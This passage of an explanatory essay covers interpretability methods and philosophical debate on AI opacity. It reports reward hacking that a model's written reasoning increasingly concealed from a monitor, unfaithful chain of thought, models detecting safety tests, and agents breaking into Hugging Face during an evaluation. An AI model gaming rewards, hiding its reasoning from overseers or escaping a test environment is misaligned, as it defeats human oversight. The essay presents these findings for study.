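The probe doesn't show that the network uses this information. Income and debt are both inputs, so traces of them may remain in the second layer even if no later calculation depends on them. To test whether the network uses the information, the engineer can remove the part of the activations that lies along the direction and let the network finish its calculation. If the applicant's score rises from 0.81 to 0.92, the concept contributed to her refusal. If the score stays at 0.81, the probe probably found something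 that the network doesn't use in her case.

An intervention tests the effect of an internal concept, as a counterfactual tests the effect of an input, but its results are harder to interpret. Because of superposition, removing one concept's direction can disturb other concepts that share its neurons. A large change can also produce activations that no real applicant's data would produce.

### Finding concepts without labels

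A probe can only find a concept that somebody thought of and labelled. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for directions without labels. It is a separate small network, and a typical one works as follows:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations, h, of one layer.
2. The first half of the autoencoder turns each h into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero.
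3. The second half has one direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds them up to get ĥ, an approximation of h.
4. Training adjusts both halves to minimise |h − ĥ|² + λ × (number of latents that aren't zero).
5. A person or another language model reads the passages in which a latent is most active and gives it a label, such as "question marks".

Many researchers call latents "features", but latents are not inputs like income. The penalty in step 4 is there because of superposition. If few concepts occur at once, the description with the fewest active latents should have one latent for each concept. In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder with three latents could ideally recover the directions for A, B and C.

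In practice, a sparse autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well with mostly the wrong concepts. In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data for which the researchers knew the true concepts. Three of the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true concepts.

Researchers can't check a real language model in this way because nobody has a list of its true concepts. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. They trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's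 safety training. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The measure was the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would get 0.5. A linear probe got 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Detectors using a single latent didn't fit the training prompts well. Detectors using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a detector using a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. When they trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's approximation ĥ instead of h, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

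The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. One of the best latents for separating the two sets of prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected such differences before comparing the methods, so the autoencoder may have contributed to the linear probe's success. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could uncover problems like this too.

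In reply to the negative results, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. This fits the DeepMind experiment, in which harmful intent was a known concept and the question marks were a surprise. But Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the DeepMind team shifted most of its effort to other topics and helped to build probes into Google's defences against misuse of Gemini. Such a probe can warn that a request is harmful without explaining why the model answered as it did.

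### Tracing how concepts combine

An explanation of an output has to include how the model's concepts led to it. Lindsey and colleagues try to trace this with *attribution graphs*, which they applied to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose latents reproduce the results of the model's neuron layers. Theirs has 30 million latents. Putting these in place of the neurons gives a "replacement model", which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes in more detail.
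2. For one particular prompt, they add back whatever the replacement gets wrong, as unexplained error, and copy the attention patterns from the original model.
3. A computer calculates how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output. The result is a graph with latents as points and contributions as arrows.
4. They remove the points and arrows that matter least, label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.
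5. They test the graph by changing groups of latents in the original model.

For instance, Claude correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. The graph contained both a shortcut and a path through latents for Texas. The researchers then suppressed the Texas latents and activated latents for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The output changed to "Sacramento", California's capital, which should not have happened if the Texas latents had accompanied the original answer without causing it.

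The last step is needed because the graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original model in a different way. Even then, some of the agreement is automatic, because the researchers hold the activations in earlier layers at their changed values, which forces some of the effects there to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

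### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because people know several ways to do it. To learn what the relevant latents respond to, the researchers gave Claude all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each was active. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 then showed two parallel paths.

- On the approximate path, latents for adding "something near 57" lead to a latent for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This leads to a latent for "the sum is near 92".
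- On the last-digit path, latents for a number ending in 9 lead to a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This leads to a latent for "the sum ends in 5".

Neither path alone determines the answer. The first narrows it to numbers close to 92, and the second to numbers ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Claude's answer.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. When they made a graph for the answer 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same latents as before. The reply therefore described a correct way to add 36 and 59, but not the way Claude had done it.

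Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, but learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers were right. Nothing in this process requires Claude's explanation to match its calculation.

An intervention supports the labels on the last-digit path. The latent for 6 + 9 was also active when Claude was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this latent with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the labels are correct, since 9 + 9 = 18 ends in 8.

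Like the explanation of the nine-parameter network, this account shows why the method produces right answers. But it is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues don't know, for example, how Claude recognises that a journal reference calls for addition.

### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

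Other results in the same paper are similarly mixed. In about half of the poems they studied, the researchers found latents for a rhyming word that were active before Claude started the line ending with it, which suggests planning. When they inserted a planned word of their own into 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. In another experiment, they made Claude give a synonym instead of an opposite, but had to activate the synonym latents at six times their normal strength. At that strength, the model may behave in ways it never does in ordinary use.

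The original graphs also treat attention as fixed, so they can't show why the model moved information from one word to another. For example, they leave out an important step in how Claude produced the opposite of "small". A later article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds some of this information, but many questions about attention remain open.

The researchers judged for themselves which explanations were "satisfying", and they could choose which prompts to study. A bank that owed explanations to particular applicants would not have that freedom. If it explained its decisions at the same success rate, three out of four applicants would get no useful account.

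### Translating activations into words

Graphs and latents take experts a long time to interpret, so researchers have recently trained language models to describe activations in plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. The second has to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

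|h − R(V(h))|²

where h is the activation, V is the copy that writes the description and R is the copy that turns it back into numbers. The idea is that a description must contain information about the activation if R can recover the activation from it. The trained systems accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic used this method to study Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations kept referring to a user whose first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The researchers also repeated the rhyming experiment by editing a description so that it referred to a mouse instead of a rabbit, then turning the edited description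 back into activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

The main weakness is that the descriptions often contain false statements. A description might name a particular king when the text only mentions his dynasty. The theme is usually right, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of false claims stays the same with more training. This isn't surprising, because training rewards descriptions that help R, whether or not they are true.

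Researchers can check a description's claim about a king against the text, but they have nothing to compare with a claim that the model has recognised a prompt as a safety test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims indirectly. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for tests than for ordinary conversations, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This is some evidence that the claims are accurate, but V, the language model that writes the descriptions, might itself recognise a test from traces of the prompt in the activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites findings that such systems often report their own knowledge instead of the studied model's, and that the conversation alone is enough to solve existing benchmarks for them.

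*Activation oracles*, a related method, answer specific questions about activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how to reduce their false answers by asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that come up often enough. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests descriptions against an intermediate concept that the model needs to complete a sentence, such as Texas when getting from Dallas to Austin. This is a more specific test than asking whether a description seems plausible.

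For now, these descriptions are most useful as leads to investigate. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model from an earlier study. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and sometimes found it without seeing the training data.

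### Reasoning that models write before answering

Many language models now write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. This seems to explain the answer in plain language, without anyone having to examine activations. It also has an advantage over Claude's account of its addition, which came after the answer. Reasoning written first can affect the answer, because it becomes part of the model's input.

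A model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. If a model changed its answer to the hinted option, the hint had presumably made the difference, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In 2026 Anthropic's alignment researchers still cite this test as a reason to be cautious about written reasoning.

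Shah and Farquhar accept that written reasoning is frequently unfaithful, but argue that this mostly happens on easy tasks. Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, so what it writes needn't match what it does. If a task is too hard to do without writing down intermediate steps, the text has to contain information that the model uses. They report experiments in which models struggled to hide their aims from a monitor on such tasks. The hint test fits this argument, because following a hint doesn't require a long calculation. Shah and Farquhar add that people may not be able to understand the information, since the argument only shows that it is in the text.

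Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a training run in which the scoring took a model's written reasoning into account. The researchers looked for shortcuts, meaning ways to get a high score without doing the task properly. Over the course of training:

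- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement, from 89 shortcuts to 80, while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the score didn't depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that making the score depend on the reasoning caused the decline. This was a small run that Google didn't use for any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

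Newer models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra seems to reason less in visible text. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt observed that it appears able to solve hard competition mathematics problems without writing out any steps. If so, Shah and Farquhar's argument guarantees informative written reasoning for fewer tasks, and people will depend more on methods that examine activations.

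### What a bank could find out about a large model

Suppose the bank replaced its network with a large language model that reads each application and decides whether to lend. Its engineers could train a probe to find a direction in the activations that represents the applicant as a woman, remove that direction, and run the same applications again. If some refusals turned into approvals, the engineers would have good evidence that gender had affected those decisions, even if it never appeared in the model's written reasoning.

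If nothing changed, the engineers couldn't conclude that gender played no part, because the model might also represent gender along directions that the probe missed, or through related facts such as a career break. Sparse autoencoders and written descriptions could suggest other concepts to test, but no current method can show that the list of concepts is complete. For some applications, an attribution graph might reveal several steps that led to the refusal. The engineers could confirm these steps by intervening and report them to the applicant as part of the reason, but they couldn't tell her in terms she would understand how much of the decision the graph had left out.

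## Whether opacity is harmless in games and other contained settings

A bank that can't fully explain why it rejects applicants may treat them unfairly without anyone noticing. If a Go program wins with a move nobody understands, it is harder to see who could complain. A natural conclusion is that opacity matters when someone could get hurt, but not in a *contained setting*, where a model's outputs cannot harm anyone inside or outside the setting.

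In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory, and there are far too many possible positions for a computer to check them all. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that relies on neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and in 2017 it beat the world champion, Ke Jie. Chesterman, in *AI’s “Black Box” Problem*, says AlphaGo's programmers could not explain how it came up with its strategies, and calls the program a "trivial example" of opacity.

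### The argument from harm

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that nobody owed Ke Jie an explanation of AlphaGo's moves, although a lender does owe one to a rejected applicant. The target is a principle, common in the ethical guidelines of companies and public bodies, that AI should always be explicable. The argument has three premises:

1. The need for an explanation attaches to a decision, not to the person or machine that makes it.
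2. A decision needs an explanation if it can cause harm, and only then.
3. Refusing someone a loan can cause harm, but a move in Go can't.

Robbins supports the first premise with a family example. His daughter has to explain herself if she hits her brother, but not if she suddenly starts dancing, and it would be silly to demand that children in general be "explicable". The same seems true of loans and Go. A loan refusal needs reasons whether a human loan officer or a network makes it, and human Go players don't have to explain their moves to each other.

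In *AI and the path to envelopment* (2019), Robbins defines harm broadly in the second premise, including financial losses, invasions of privacy and restrictions on autonomy. An explanation is supposed to let a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision, so it has to give the considerations behind the decision. AlphaGo's designers could explain that it simulated many continuations and played the move its search had visited most. That doesn't tell anyone what was good about the move, but nobody needed to overrule it. A loan officer, however, needs to know whether a refusal depended on the applicant's skin colour. Robbins advises against using opaque models for such decisions, partly because anyone able to judge a model's reasons could write the rules by hand.

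The third premise needs a small correction, because professional players compete for money and reputation, and a strong move can make an opponent lose either. But players accept this risk when they agree to play, and a human who won with the same move would owe them nothing. It would be safer to say that a legal move in Go can't wrong anyone.

The second premise is more doubtful because it makes two claims, either of which could be false. One is that every harmful decision needs an explanation, which supports the conclusion about loans. The other is that harmless decisions never need one, which supports the conclusion about Go.

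Harm may also be the wrong thing to measure. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, compares COMPAS with an imaginary cancer-risk score that is equally opaque and also uses postcodes. A doctor could reasonably tell a patient that she needs extra screening because people in her area get more cancer. A judge would be giving a bad reason if he refused parole because people in the prisoner's area commit more crimes, since the prisoner could reply that what matters is what he himself would do. Mistakes could be serious in both cases, so the amount of harm doesn't explain the difference.

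### What a wrong answer costs

Robbins divides decisions into harmful and harmless ones, but in the argument from *inductive risk*, the harm from an error is a matter of degree. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false claim, and many philosophers of science hold that we need more evidence for a claim when a mistake about it would do more damage.

Suppose that acting on a right output gains 1, acting on a wrong one loses L, and doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If the chance of error is p, the average result of acting is

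(1 − p) − pL

This is above zero when p is less than 1 / (1 + L).

| Loss from a wrong output (L) | Acting pays if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

The bank's pass mark of 0.90 fits the middle row, and makes sense if a default costs the bank nine times what it earns from a repaid loan. The network gives the applicant a 19% chance of default, so lending to her would lose the bank, on average, 0.9 times what it earns from a repaid loan (0.81 − 0.19 × 9). This calculation includes only the bank's gains and losses, not the harm to the applicant if she is refused.

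Someone playing Go for fun could happily take hints from a program that is right 60% of the time. But if a right answer gained 1 and a wrong one lost 999, acting on the same program's advice would lose an average of 399 each time. The advice would be worth following only if it were wrong less than 0.1% of the time, and showing that takes far more testing than showing that an error rate is below 50%.

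Sullivan applies this idea to opacity in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*. Sullivan argues that when errors have worse consequences, researchers need stronger outside evidence that the patterns a model finds are real, and need to know more about which patterns it uses. The examples include a network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs, and another, built with roughly the same method, that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces.

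The two networks are about equally opaque, but doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer. The idea that faces reveal sexual orientation needs much stronger evidence, because it is scientifically controversial and people have used similar theories to justify racism and eugenics. The researchers had wanted to support a theory about the shape of faces, but saliency maps suggested that their network relied heavily on makeup and hairstyle. Sullivan would demand much less checking for a network that reads handwritten digits.

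Sullivan's claim is about using models to understand the world, and she explicitly sets aside whether to deploy them. Extending her claim to deployment requires a further argument, because the formula above includes an error rate but no term for explanation. An opaque model with a proven error rate of 0.05% would pass even the strictest test in the table. Inductive risk is therefore a reason to demand explanations only if they reveal errors or doubts that other evidence would not.

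### What players can learn from an opaque program

Explanations can be valuable even when nobody is at risk. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised both Lee and the commentators. Players still discuss the move, and would like to know why it worked so that they can play better. Robbins accepts that explanations have this kind of value, and mentions that the chess champion Garry Kasparov might learn from an explanation of a computer's move. But Robbins thinks programmers do nothing wrong if they don't provide one.

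Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to provide it. AlphaZero is a later DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. The researchers looked for concepts in its activations that human players might not have:

1. They found positions where AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play to another.
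2. They recorded the activations along the preferred line, z⁺, and along the worse line, z⁻. A computer then looked for a direction v, with as many zeros as possible, such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. Each such direction was a candidate concept.
3. They kept a concept only if another AI system played better after studying examples of it, and if it seemed to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.
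4. They picked out positions that illustrated each remaining concept and turned them into puzzles.

In one puzzle, most players would keep attacking the black king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board.

Four leading grandmasters solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) give the scores in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study.

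| Grandmaster | Score before studying | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles. If the researchers divided these evenly among the three stages, the fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle, from 6 out of 16 to 7. The study describes no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so practice or easier puzzles could account for part of the improvement. The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, not games won. The teaching failed for one concept.

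Even so, the results suggest that AlphaZero's network contained concepts that the world's best players could still learn. The players learned them from well-chosen examples because the researchers found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them.

Players may also learn from opaque programs just by studying their moves. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured "tension", which is how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on each other. When tension is high, one move affects several fights at once. Tension rose over time, bringing human play closer to that of strong programs, and was highest in 2016–2019, just after AlphaGo's victory. But the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were improving but still much weaker than AlphaGo, and a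 study of past games can't establish what caused it.

None of this refutes Robbins, who denies only that there is a duty to explain harmless decisions. But it does show that opacity in games has a disadvantage, because if nobody can explain why a move works, players have to work out the reason themselves or do without it.

### A superhuman program with a gross flaw

An explanation might also show when not to rely on a program. Robbins imagines someone who picks a chess move because it makes the board look balanced. The move may happen to be the best one, but nobody who knew the reason would take that player's advice about the next move.

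KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program that researchers trained solely to beat it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo then fails to protect in time. The attacker isn't good at Go in general, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily beat such programs.

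KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. The table shows results before and after this change. With more search, KataGo examines more positions before each move.

| KataGo version | Search per move (visits) | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the attack | 1 | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Before training on the attack | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
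| After training on the attack (2023) | 1 | 118 of 2,000 |
| After training on the attack (2023) | 600 | 0 of 400 |

The repair worked only until the researchers trained their attacker a little further. It then beat the updated KataGo too, in one game even when KataGo used 100,000 visits per move. The developer added more examples in 2024, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker, which aims for a bigger and more oblong ring, still won 56% of its games against a version using 65,536 visits. Training on attacks may have narrowed the range of attacks that work, but it has not removed the flaw.

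KataGo's record against people only covered the kinds of positions that good players produce, so the chance of error in the formula above depends on who chooses the inputs. KataGo is almost certain to beat a human champion, but it would very likely have lost to the original attacker. Robbins similarly warns against treating a good record as evidence that a particular decision was right. If the world's best heart surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, her record is no reason to think the sponge belongs there.

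In Go, such a flaw loses a game. A medical model with an equally strong record could have a similar flaw, which might show up only when the model was used on unusual patients. However, KataGo is better evidence for testing models with hostile inputs than for demanding explanations. The researchers found the flaw by training an opponent rather than by interpreting KataGo's weights, and knowing about the flaw was not enough to fix it. An explanation of how KataGo evaluates the safety of a ring of stones might help its developer find a more general fix.

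### Fraud alerts and moles

Robbins would also allow opaque models outside games, and gives several examples of useful systems that supposedly need no explanation. In one, a bank's model flags a card payment as suspicious, and the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the payment. Robbins considers false alarms annoying but harmless, because the customer makes the final decision.

Card-fraud detection is a good case for opacity, mainly because the customer knows whether she made the payment and can usually undo a mistake quickly. A refused loan applicant can't tell whether the decision was wrong or quickly reverse it. Suppose a false alarm causes $5 worth of trouble and catching a fraud saves $495. Locking the card is then worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above 1%, so the bank could justify many false alarms. But a traveller whose card stops working at a hotel desk at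 midnight may have nowhere to sleep, and the bank should at least check whether the same customers keep getting false alarms.

The network that recognises skin cancer is a harder case. Robbins writes that if it labels a mole malignant, the patient simply gets a biopsy. But it can also label a malignant mole harmless, and the patient may then go without treatment and die. By the second premise of the argument from harm, its decisions would need an explanation.

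Robbins thinks that if an algorithm classifies moles better than dermatologists do, its decisions don't need to be explained, because dermatologists classify moles by looking at them, can't fully say what they look for, and don't have to explain their judgement. This may be right, but the argument relies on human practice and accuracy, not harmlessness. If it succeeds, some decisions that can kill need no explanation, so the second premise is too strong.

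The network also does worse on dark skin, because most of its training photographs showed fair skin. Robbins treats this as a problem of reliability rather than opacity. The network is bad at classifying moles on dark skin, but it doesn't count the darkness of the skin as evidence for or against cancer. An explanation of one patient's result would probably not reveal this weakness. A description of the training photographs would suggest it, and a test on patients with dark skin would show whether it exists.

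### The cardiac-arrest detector

Robbins's boldest example is a system that monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to possible cardiac arrests. Robbins claims that it "cannot" cause harm because, at worst, it misses a cardiac arrest and leaves the dispatcher no worse off than without it. On this view, we should judge the system only by its accuracy, which Robbins gives as 93%, compared with 73% for human operators.

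Robbins mentions two obvious objections. Dispatchers might come to assume that there is no cardiac arrest unless the system raises an alert. The system might also cause emergency services to send an ambulance that nobody needs.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested the detector in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019 (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). Whenever the detector flagged a call as a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly either showed the dispatcher the alert or suppressed it. The main comparison covered 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests.

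| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Yet across all the calls it processed, the detector recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. Dispatchers who saw the alerts still missed 22 arrests that the detector had flagged. The detector's accuracy alone was therefore not enough to establish whether using it would help patients.

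Its alerts were also usually wrong, because cardiac arrests are rare. Of 169,049 calls, 1,110 concerned confirmed arrests, and the detector caught about 940 of them. It also raised false alarms on 2.6% of the other calls, or almost 4,400. As a result, 17.8% of its alerts were right, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions.

Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that false alarms could take ambulances away from other patients.

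Robbins is wrong that the detector can't do harm, although the trial doesn't report that anyone was harmed in this way. Whether to act on its alerts depends on whether recognising one more arrest is worth 28 needless emergency responses. It may well be, because survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions.

The trial couldn't test whether dispatchers would rely too much on the detector. That danger arises when the detector raises no alert, and the researchers randomised only calls on which it did. Hildt reports that the detector missed fewer patients than the dispatchers, and that the dispatchers also missed the patients it missed. If so, a missing alert would rarely mislead a dispatcher who would otherwise have recognised an arrest. But this could change if dispatchers came to trust the detector and listened less carefully.

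Opacity may also have prevented the detector from doing good. *To explain or not to explain?*, whose authors include two of the detector's developers, points out that an alert didn't show which words had triggered it or how confident the system was. With only seconds to decide, dispatchers couldn't judge whether an alert was right, and may have ignored it for that reason. Highlighting the relevant words might help, if the highlighting accurately reflects what triggered the alert. Hildt cautions that no study has investigated why dispatchers ignored the alerts. Poor training and the many false alarms could also explain it.

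### Confining the system instead of explaining it

Robbins proposes confining opaque systems instead of explaining them, and calls this *envelopment*. In robotics, an envelope is the space that a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi illustrates the idea with dishwashing. A humanoid robot in a kitchen might scrub a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate. A dishwasher avoids these problems because people have built a closed box around a simple machine. Floridi argues that envelopes make robots effective, and Robbins adds that they make opaque systems acceptable.

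To build an envelope, people need to know five things about a system. They don't include how it reaches its outputs.

| What people need to know | AlphaGo | Mole classifier | The bank's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Go games | Photographs of moles, mostly on fair skin | Records of past loans |
| Boundaries (the situations it will meet) | Go boards | Patients like those in the training data | Applications to this bank |
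| Inputs | A position on the board | A photograph of a mole | Four numbers |
| Function | To win at Go | To recognise malignant moles | To predict repayment |
| Outputs | A legal move | Malignant or not malignant | A probability |

Robbins argues that if people can't foresee all of a system's inputs, its outputs must be harmless whatever the input is. AlphaGo meets this condition because it would produce only Go moves even if someone fed it live video from security cameras. A machine that fires bullets might be acceptable in a bulletproof room if it fires only on command.

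Opacity is not harmless in a driverless car, because the car can meet almost any situation on the road and its outputs can kill. To envelop it, a city might have to ban pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers from its roads and install signs that send signals to the cars. Robbins holds that people should not use a machine they cannot envelop. Floridi worries that people will build such envelopes and then have to arrange their lives around the machines.

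Knowing the five things isn't enough to make an opaque model acceptable. The last column of the table is complete, but Robbins still objects to opaque models for loans because a refusal can harm the applicant. AlphaGo is acceptable because its outputs are harmless. The mole classifier is in between. Using it only on the kinds of skin in its training data makes errors rarer, but a missed cancer is as dangerous as before.

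In terms of inductive risk, an envelope can reduce the chance of error, p, or the loss from an error, L. Restricting the inputs mostly reduces p, and restricting the outputs mostly reduces L. If L is close to zero, as in Go, the envelope is enough to make the system safe. Otherwise, someone still has to show that errors are rare enough.

### When containment fails

A system can stop being contained without anyone changing the model. If the bank used its network only to study old loans, a wrong score would hurt nobody. Once a loan officer starts refusing people because of the scores, the same network can harm them. Whether a setting is contained therefore depends on what people do with the outputs, which can change long after the last check.

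A badly chosen function can also break an envelope. Robbins imagines a version of AlphaGo whose function is to stop the opponent from winning, and which messes up the board when it is about to lose. The real AlphaGo could only output legal moves, so it couldn't have done this even if its designers had described its goal carelessly.

Many newer systems have no such restriction. Robbins's proposal rules out general AI, which would accept unlimited inputs and perform many different tasks, but in 2019 Robbins dismissed such AI as "not even on the horizon". Developers now let general-purpose language models write and run programs, so nobody can list all their possible outputs in advance. Even a test environment may not contain them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, as the evaluation group METR reported that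 August.

The claim that a setting is contained is itself open to inductive risk. If a successful test gains 1 and an escape loses 999, the test is worth running only if the chance of escape is below 0.1%. It is easy to show that the chance is that low for a program that can only name a point on a Go board, even without understanding its network. Showing the same for an agent that can run programs would require knowing which other computers it could reach and what it could do there. Robbins concedes that it would be "incredibly difficult" to establish that a system has no risk of causing harm.

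Some harms also build up too slowly for an envelope to prevent them. Robbins draws a comparison with guns, which people understand and control well, but which have led to many deaths in the United States because they are easily available. An opaque system could likewise stay within its limits in every use and still change society for the worse. A dispatcher who has worked with a detector for ten years might no longer be able to recognise a cardiac arrest without it, even if no single alert did harm.

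## Whether proven accuracy can replace explanation

Robbins opposes using opaque models for decisions that can harm people. Other philosophers draw almost the opposite conclusion, because accuracy matters most when mistakes are dangerous. Suppose 10,000 patients have a certain cancer, and their doctors can use either an opaque model that misses 5% of cases or an interpretable one that misses 8%. The interpretable model would leave 300 more people undiagnosed, so anyone who prefers it has to say why having an explanation justifies those missed diagnoses.

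*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) connects such arguments with John Rawls's idea that a procedure can be just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. The usual example is a criminal trial. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, but a verdict can still be justified if the court followed rules that usually convict the guilty and free the innocent. On this view, a hospital may use an opaque model if the model is right often enough.

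### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Medicine has few well-tested laws like those a structural engineer can use to explain a bridge, and its theories have often misled doctors. Surgeons removed as much breast tissue as they could because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted the theory. London concludes that where causal knowledge is this patchy, careful testing is a better reason for trust than an explanation, and that insisting on explainable models can harm patients.

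The comparison with drugs is helpful but sets a high standard, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug. An accuracy test only measures how often a model's outputs match the right answers in a set of records, which is more like showing that a drug kills bacteria in a dish. London recognises this, and wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks on which developers have tested it. He also wants hospitals to compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. The cardiac-arrest detector shows why such trials are needed, because it was more accurate than the dispatchers but didn't clearly help them.

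### A broader idea of reliability

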